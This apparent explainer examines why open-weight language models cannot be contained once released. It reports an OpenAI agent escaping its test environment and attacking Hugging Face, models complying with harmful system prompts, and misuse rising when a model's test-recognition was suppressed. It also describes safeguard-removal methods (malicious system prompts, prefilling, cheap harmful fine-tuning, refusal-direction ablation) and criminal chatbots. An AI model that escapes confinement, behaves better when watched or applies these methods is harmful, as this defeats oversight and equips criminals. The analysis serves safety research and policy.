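# The containment problem in widely distributed AI: how open access lets users remove safeguards

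## What is the containment problem in AI?

The containment problem in AI is the difficulty of controlling a capable model once anyone can get a copy of it. On 2 April 2026, Google released its Gemma 4 language models for anyone to download, announcing them on its open source blog in *Gemma 4* (2026). The maker of a program that removes models' tendency to refuse harmful requests told the Financial Times that he had stripped Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. By his count, people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026, republished by the Irish Times).

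The counts come from someone with a stake in the program's popularity, but Google did not contest the general point. It told the newspaper that the technique is a known challenge for every open model, and that its own models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Unless Google tries to remove the safeguards during those evaluations, it learns little from them about the altered version that someone else can put online an hour and a half after launch.

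### Suleyman's definitions

The phrase, in this sense, comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". It defines the containment problem as technology's "predisposition to diffuse widely in waves", with effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can predict or control. This tendency works against efforts at containment, which may or may not succeed.

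The book's chapter on the subject, which the publisher reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), gives a fuller wording. There the ability extends to every stage of a technology's development and deployment, and in some circumstances it includes stopping the technology from spreading at all. That addition matters for AI because a developer who plans to publish a model has far more control over it before publication than afterwards.

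Suleyman's argument is mostly historical. As useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, they spread, and their makers lose control of what people do with them. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted it for music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. The book's opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", a fair summary of the dilemma he thinks we face.

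A list of inventions that escaped their inventors' control is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the technologies that stayed under control. In a 2023 interview, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman himself cited aircraft as a technology that strict licensing had contained. He also thought that people could keep control of AI because it depends on chips and cables, and because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment", even for a model that is fully open and online. The point about chips still holds to some extent. But a published model is a file that people can copy without leaving a trace that any regulator would see, whereas a regulator can find every airliner and every factory that makes one.

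### Containment and confinement

Journalists also use "containment" to mean keeping one running AI system inside a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the models "broke containment". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* uses "confinement" instead, which is more useful because it leaves "containment" free to mean limiting the spread of a technology.

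Confinement fails when a system gets out of the place where its operator put it. The operator still holds the model and can switch it off, as OpenAI could once it noticed. Containment can fail without the system escaping, because people can copy a model's file once its developer publishes it or a thief steals it. The model may still be behaving exactly as its developer intended. A better-sealed test environment would not have helped Google with Gemma 4, and a ban on publishing models would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

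Suleyman uses "containment" loosely enough to cover some of both problems. Axios summarized his argument as a need to contain AI in case it escapes human control, which sounds more like the Hugging Face incident than a user retraining a downloaded model.

### What a developer releases

A language model is a very long calculation. A program turns text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers called **weights** (or parameters), and arrives at a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. In symbols, the model computes

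$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Everything the model has learned lies in $\theta$, and whoever has a copy of $\theta$ and a computer large enough to hold it has the model.

The files are not especially large. The biggest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, less than some video games. Google says in its main announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, that the model fits on a single data-centre chip. Compressed versions run on consumer graphics cards.

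Developers train the weights in stages. In pretraining, they start with random numbers and run the model over a vast amount of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge of grammar, code and chemistry. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

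The developer then turns this text-continuing model into an assistant with a shorter round of training. Part of it is safety training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests or gives it examples of refusals to imitate. Refusal is a learned pattern, spread through the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and the file contains no separate list of forbidden subjects.

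A model can contain dangerous knowledge and still refuse to provide it. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help a terrorist, from its trained behaviour, which determines how much of that help it gives. The commentary reports a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Only 57 per cent were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the material. Two of the 27 models had already had their safety training deliberately removed, which lowers the refusal figure slightly, but refusal is evidently still probabilistic rather than guaranteed.

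Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a company that runs it as a service can filter its inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the company's own computers, so someone who downloads the model gets only the trained refusals, which are part of the weights. Whoever runs the downloaded copy can choose whether to rebuild the other safeguards.

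People ordinarily adapt a finished model in one of two ways. The lighter one is a **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's messages, such as "answer as a bank's customer assistant and discuss only accounts". It changes "the text so far" but not $\theta$. The business behind a commercial service writes the system prompt, but a user who downloads the model can write their own.

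**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights themselves. Google encourages this in its Gemma 4 announcement, which invites people to customise the models on hardware as modest as a gaming graphics card. The announcement cites earlier successes, including a Bulgarian language model from the institute INSAIT and a project with Yale University on cancer therapy. Before Gemma 4 came out, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and built over 100,000 variants. Most of those developers presumably had harmless aims. But safety training also works by adjusting weights to favour some replies over others, so a person who can fine-tune a model for Bulgarian can, in principle, also train it to stop refusing requests.

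### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A **closed model** stays with its developer, and other people can use it only through a website or a programming interface. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer can then update, restrict, or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. These abilities closely match Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition of containment. Closed models can still cause harm, and skilled users have used prompts to get past the safeguards of even the most advanced ones, but the developer can at least notice and respond.

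An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download. People with enough computing power can run it, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot alter copies that others have downloaded, and if it publishes an improved version, it cannot make anyone install it.

In ordinary software, "open source" means that the code is public and that anyone may inspect, modify and redistribute it. Companies and newspapers use the term more loosely in AI. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Meta introduced the model as open source and published its weights, but not its training data or all of its code. The missing data is a serious loss for scientists who want to know why the model behaves as it does, but it hardly matters for containment. Someone with the weights can run and retrain the model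 immediately without the original data, whereas someone with the training code but not the weights would first have to pay for pretraining again.

Licences also matter less than one might expect. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. Other developers attach conditions to their licences, but these don't stop people who are willing to break them.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

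In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It published larger and larger versions over the following months while watching for abuse, and released all 1.5 billion weights that November. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, CFG recounts, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. In March researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca for less than $600. They took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed public. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for general download that July. Open-weight development then shifted towards China. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and other Chinese laboratories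 followed with strong open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026. By October 2026, researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* thought that China's embrace of open weights was closing its gap with the United States.

### Who releases strong open-weight models now

At the end of 2026, four of the main publishers of open-weight models are Chinese: Moonshot (the Kimi series), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, and Z.ai (GLM), which is known in China as Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likened GLM-5.3's hacking ability to that of a closed model that their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months earlier. Another main publisher, Mistral, is French. In the United States, Meta released an 816-billion-weight model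 on 15 October, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, with test results that put it well ahead of Meta's model.

Amazon's comparison is a convenient overview of the field, but Amazon ran the tests itself and has a competing model. DeepSWE is a public programming test, and AI SWE is a private one that Amazon built from tasks it keeps out of its training data. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

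| Model | Developer | Weights | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | open | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
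| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

The best open model beats all three closed ones on the public test but trails them by a wide margin on the private test. The gap is even wider on Amazon's longest tasks, where Ergo scores 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 72.6. The private figures probably deserve more weight, because developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not. These figures fit the usual view that open models trail the best closed models by some months.

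Some companies publish one model and hold back a better one. Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta plans to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Google similarly offers Gemma for download but keeps its Gemini models on its own servers.

Not everyone who can download the largest of these models can run them. The commentary *Guardrails Under Test* concedes that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large to run on a home computer, but treats this as a logistical problem that disappears once someone with enough machines hosts an altered copy for everyone else.

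## What can users change with instructions alone?

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to give it different instructions. This takes no machine-learning skill and leaves the weights unchanged. How much a malicious user can achieve this way depends on the model's other protections and which of those the user also controls.

### The layers around a deployed model

The provider of a hosted model can back up its monitoring by checking who its customers are and closing the accounts of those who break its rules. Its filters are usually smaller models that classify text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a flagged request gets either a refusal or an answer from a less capable model.

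The provider writes the system prompt for its own app. Anthropic publishes the one for Claude, which includes a rule against giving information for making weapons or harmful substances. The developer also trains refusals into the weights. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the model may lack the information to answer.

The table shows who controls each layer under four kinds of access. In a hosted fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them.

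| Layer | Chat app | Developer interface | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and monitoring | Provider | Provider | Provider | Nobody |
| Filters on input and output | Provider | Provider | Provider | User |
| System prompt | Provider | User | User | User |
| Trained refusals | Provider | Provider | User, within the provider's checks | User |
| Missing knowledge | Provider | Provider | User, within the provider's checks | User, by further training |

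Suppose a user of the chat app asks for help with a serious crime. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If it doesn't, the system prompt instructs the model to decline such requests, and the model's training also makes it more likely to decline. A second filter can check the reply, and the provider can ban the user based on its records.

A user could open a developer account and write a system prompt that presents a harmful request as routine work. The app's own system prompt would no longer apply, nor would any safety fixes the provider had made in it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the company's report on its tests of the model), updates to the Claude app's system prompt had largely dealt with some weaknesses in child safety, and the company was still working to fix them in training. A business using the developer interface would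 not have had those updates unless it copied them in. However, the filters, the model's trained refusals and the provider's ability to monitor the account would all remain.

Hosted fine-tuning also lets users try to remove the model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have tampered with models through such services. But the provider can inspect the training examples, and the altered model still runs on the provider's computers.

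Users who run downloaded weights have no account that the developer can close, and Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable. These users also write the system prompt and can retrain the model if it still refuses.

### Why models rank the system prompt above the user

The program that runs a chat model joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the reply so far into one text, with markers to show who wrote which part. The model predicts each next token from this whole text. Training can make the model likely to follow the system prompt over the user's messages, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

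Developers have good reasons to train it that way. A shop's assistant would be useless if customers could talk it into inventing discounts, and an assistant that reads web pages has to ignore commands that strangers have hidden in them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the ranking that OpenAI uses. Messages from OpenAI itself come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and last any text that a tool such as a search engine returns. (OpenAI reserves the name "system message" for its own. The instructions that a business writes, which are a system prompt in the sense used here, go in the "developer message".)

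The rule for conflicts is simple enough to write down. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $S_k$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the party ranked $k$-th. Starting from the top, the model narrows the set at each rank,

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap S_k,$$

unless that would leave no reply at all, in which case it ignores the $k$-th party's instructions and $R_k = R_{k-1}$.

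The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should not reveal it.

Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow higher-ranked messages when they conflict with lower-ranked ones. During training, a second model repeatedly rewrote the lower-ranked message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked rule, and short programs graded the replies. Across 16 tests, the average share of replies that respected the ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The trained model did slightly worse on a measure of user preference.

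All of this assumes that the person at the top of the ranking is trustworthy. If a criminal sets $S_1$, the rule puts the criminal's instructions ahead of the objections of an innocent user further down. Someone who runs a downloaded model can write every message, whatever its rank.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users of its services can override, mostly about catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaking the law. Most other behaviour is set by defaults that customers can change. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match it. In a downloaded model, such rules can exist only as trained refusals, which compete with the model's training to follow its system prompt.

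### How often hostile instructions work

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested five models through their developer interfaces. They instructed each to give false answers to health questions in a formal, scientific tone, then asked it each of ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers.

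Those models are now old, and false health advice is probably easier to elicit than help with weapons. OpenAI's document lists truthfulness among the defaults that an explicit instruction can override. That makes sense for fiction or debate practice, but the model then has to determine when a customer has some other purpose. The study still shows that a model can refuse a request in one company's app and comply in another's. Most of its results come from closed models, which their providers were running at the time.

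Models seem to need specific training to resist malicious system prompts. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that early versions would often follow clearly harmful system prompts, even extreme ones, despite a normally strong aversion to such uses. In simulated settings, they helped with illegal purchases and with planning attacks. The company found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem required several changes to training. The finished model complied "very rarely", and generally only when the tester had also written the opening of its replies.

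Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. Users of a chat app cannot do it, but anyone running a downloaded model always can, and Anthropic's developer interface also allowed it at the time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, combined prefilling with malicious system prompts on three small open-weight models, two of which had special safety training. The models gave substantially more harmful replies, even though their weights were unchanged. Developers who harden a model only against retraining may therefore leave an easier attack open.

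Newer models generally resist misuse better, but not every release improves on the last. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 test sessions per model, in which one model probed the model being tested and another scored the results. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. But a month earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor, and in September it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse.

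Such tests may also overstate how safe the models are. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse then rose modestly.

What does a changed system prompt do to a model's judgement? Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, from its general reluctance to refuse, $c$:

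$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. $c$ shifted in the same direction in all 13 models, while $d'$ changed much less, and not as consistently.

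In percentage terms, with $d'$ held at 2.4 (within the range Gupta and Tanwisuth found), going from "refuse" to "answer" prompts lowers refusals of unsafe requests from about 82 to 74 per cent and wrong refusals of safe requests from about 7 to 4 per cent. The change is modest, but the prompts were ordinary, and even the "answer" prompts asked for direct answers only where safe. The evidence is thin for the three closed models, each tested on only about 30 requests. Still, the result suggests that a permissive system prompt mainly makes a model less likely to refuse and leaves its ability to spot dangerous requests largely intact.

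### Grok in 2025

The best-documented public cases come from xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed a recent hire and said the company had removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

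On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning. The modification bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and have a team watch for incidents around the clock.

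The July incident was worse and seems to have been unintentional. Late on 7 July, an update brought some old instructions back into use, and over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed and varied parts of the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company identified three: Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over refusing, so it echoed any hatred already there.

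Instructions that look harmless can still lead to harmful conduct. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer might well have approved them.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that NDTV quotes. That is right in the sense that nobody had changed the weights. But a model's training determines how it reacts to a line about political correctness, and xAI had an interest in blaming the update. Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a complaint about the model. Grok was in trouble again in March 2026 for racist posts in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), so the old instructions were probably not its only weakness.

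In each of the 2025 cases, xAI controlled the instructions and could correct them within hours or days, but it could not have corrected the same three lines if someone else had been using them with a downloaded model.

### ChaosGPT

An early attempt to give an AI agent a destructive goal needed little more than a new instruction. In April 2023 an anonymous YouTube channel presented ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model write its own next prompts and act on them. The channel gave it several goals, including destroying humanity. ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5, which ran through OpenAI's official developer interface, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

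The agent achieved little. It searched the web for nuclear weapons and saved notes on what it found, and a Twitter account posted in its name. The video had over 119,000 views within a week, according to Know Your Meme. The goal was extremely harmful, but GPT-3.5 was a poor agent and had no means of acting on what it read. This outcome is only weak evidence that the same instruction would be safe to give a 2026 model, which can work on its own for many hours. It does show that an instruction changes what a model attempts without making the model more capable.

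### Criminal chatbots behind new instructions

Criminals can sell a hostile system prompt as a product. The first well-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and ran on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Access cost roughly €60 to €100 a month. The service shut down that August, on the day a journalist identified the man behind it, but other sellers took over the name.

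*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, examined two successors to WormGPT. Their sellers advertised them on a criminal forum in October 2024 and February 2025, and customers used both through the messaging service Telegram. One seller's channel had about 7,500 members, not all of whom were necessarily paying customers. Both bots wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request.

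Simonovich then got the bots to reveal their system prompts. He concluded that one used Grok through xAI's developer interface, with instructions from the seller to ignore its safeguards. The other appeared to run on Mixtral, a model whose weights Mistral had published. Its system prompt mentioned Mixtral, and the bot gave technical details consistent with that model. Simonovich thought the seller had probably fine-tuned it as well, but he did not establish this.

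A chatbot's statements about its own origins are poor evidence, since models get such things wrong and sellers can instruct them to give false answers. The leaked prompt makes the Mixtral identification fairly convincing, but the Grok identification depends more on the chatbot's own statements. CyberScoop notes that criminal services of this kind usually build on open-source models, so one built on Grok would be unusual.

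If the identifications are right, the seller using Grok needed an account with xAI, which could see the traffic and cut it off. The bot was still answering when Simonovich tested it, some time after its February advertisement. Mistral could also have closed the other seller's account if that seller was renting Mixtral from Mistral's own service, but a seller running a downloaded copy would have had no account for Mistral to close.

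## How does changing a model's weights remove its safety behaviour or make it malicious?

Someone who has a model's weights can change how it responds to any instruction. This takes little work because safety training alters a model far less than pretraining does. Safety training mostly affects whether the model uses knowledge it already has, and Casper and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to remove. A person who undoes the safety training can therefore get that knowledge from the model without having to train it in.

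### How new training undoes old training

Fine-tuning works much like pretraining. The training program takes a request paired with a desired reply and calculates a **loss**, which is low when the model already finds that reply probable:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(\text{reply}_i \mid \text{request}_i).$$

It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

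where the gradient $\nabla L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula contains only the new examples. If a change that helps with them harms some earlier behaviour, the loss does not register the harm.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows what can happen. All it does is refuse or comply, and its probability of refusing is

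$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a + b\,h,$$

with $h=1$ for a harmful request and $h=0$ for a harmless one. Suppose safety training has left $a=-3$ and $b=6$. The model then refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones.

Now someone fine-tunes it to comply with harmful requests, with $\eta = 1$. The loss is $-\log(1-P)$, and its gradient for each weight is $P$, so the first step subtracts 0.95 from both weights. The model refuses 75 per cent of harmful requests after one step, 40 per cent after two and 23 per cent after three. The steps are largest at the start, when the model is most likely to refuse.

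Training on harmless examples has the same effect, but more slowly. With $h=0$ the gradient changes only $a$, and by 0.05 in the first step, because the model already answers nearly every harmless request. But $a$ also counts towards the score for harmful requests. After 35 steps the model refuses 88 per cent of those, and after 100 steps 77 per cent, although the new training included no harmful requests. Researchers call this kind of loss **catastrophic forgetting**. Real models have billions of weights and more room to keep two behaviours separate, so experiments are needed to find out how much they forget.

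### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured both effects in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5, the most harmful. The starting figures vary because each set of training data came with its own system prompt.

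| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training on the ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and took five steps for Llama 2. Both models are now obsolete, but the weakness persists. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) successfully tampered with all 21 open-weight models they tested. They also note that people can get harmful training past the checks on hosted fine-tuning services.

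The lower half of the table worries me less for what it says about criminals than for what it implies about everyone else.

A company might fine-tune a model as a homework helper for schools, assume that its refusals are intact, and give children a version with weakened refusals. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering. Some of the 100,000 Gemma variants that people built before Gemma 4 may well have lost refusals without their makers noticing.

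Qi and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour weakens because of forgetting and because training a model to be as helpful as possible conflicts with training it to refuse requests. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals of other requests. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful replies from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still well above the original 5.5 per cent.

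### The first few words

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, so it is odd that ten can outweigh them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer an explanation. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the versions that had only been through pretraining. For each position $k$ in a harmful reply, they calculated how far apart the two versions' predictions were:

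$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

Here $v$ runs over every token that could come at position $k$, given the request and the harmful reply up to that point. $D_k$ is zero if the two versions make the same predictions. $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their replies.

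Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 per cent of its replies with "I am unable". These openings can prevent most harmful replies on their own. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the requests and Gemma to 85.4 per cent, but the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent when the researchers made the replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The models had learned from ordinary text in pretraining that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

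If a safety-trained model's reply already began with a few harmful tokens, the chance that it would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50 per cent, which is why prefilling is so effective. Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a reply most. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at those tokens, as in the toy model, where the steps were largest while the old behaviour was strongest. The share of requests that Llama 2 answered harmfully rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

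Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods lead to this shortcut. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, because it would be unnatural to write part of a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own replies. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

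Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal activity get clearer as a harmful reply goes on. The information needed to stop is therefore present, but the model's trained behaviour makes little use of it.

### A direction for refusal

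While a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along one of these directions, the more strongly that concept is present.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model's internal activations, they found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe replies. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. For example,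 Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These opposite effects make it very likely that the direction is a cause of refusal and not just something that accompanies it.

The models' other abilities barely changed. Removing the direction lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by one to four points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The computing for a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5, and programs now automate the whole process.

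A system prompt can still reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests after such a change. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent when it had Meta's standard system prompt and 79.9 per cent when it had none. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, and anyone running either model can leave it out.

Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say they don't know what the direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" and only lead to refusal indirectly. Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction, but not that it is much harder to remove. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety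 across languages, summarises other work in which many directions could control refusal and recognising harm was separate from refusing. A model can apparently stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful.

### Obedient, newly skilled or hostile

A model that has lost its refusals usually obeys anyone, so it answers dangerous questions but still responds normally to ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in their models' chat personality apart from refusal. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal use, which it never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with questions designed to bring out malicious answers. It gave them 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a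 vulnerable user. That is a serious fault, but the model was not malicious in general. How much a model without refusals could help a criminal depends on the safety gap, which is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

Teaching a model harmful skills that it lacks takes more work than removing its safeguards, because somebody has to collect the missing material and pay for enough training for the model to learn it. Ten examples can get a model to use chemistry that it learned in pretraining, but they are too few to teach it a chemistry course. Casper and colleagues treat adding harmful skills as a separate threat from removing safeguards. Their clearest example is image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

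A model can also become hostile, meaning it gives malicious answers to people who didn't ask for them. Most criminals would have little use for such a model, because they want accurate help and it might sabotage them too. A hostile model can still refuse harmful requests, as the best-known one did when its makers asked for a napalm recipe.

### The insecure code experiment

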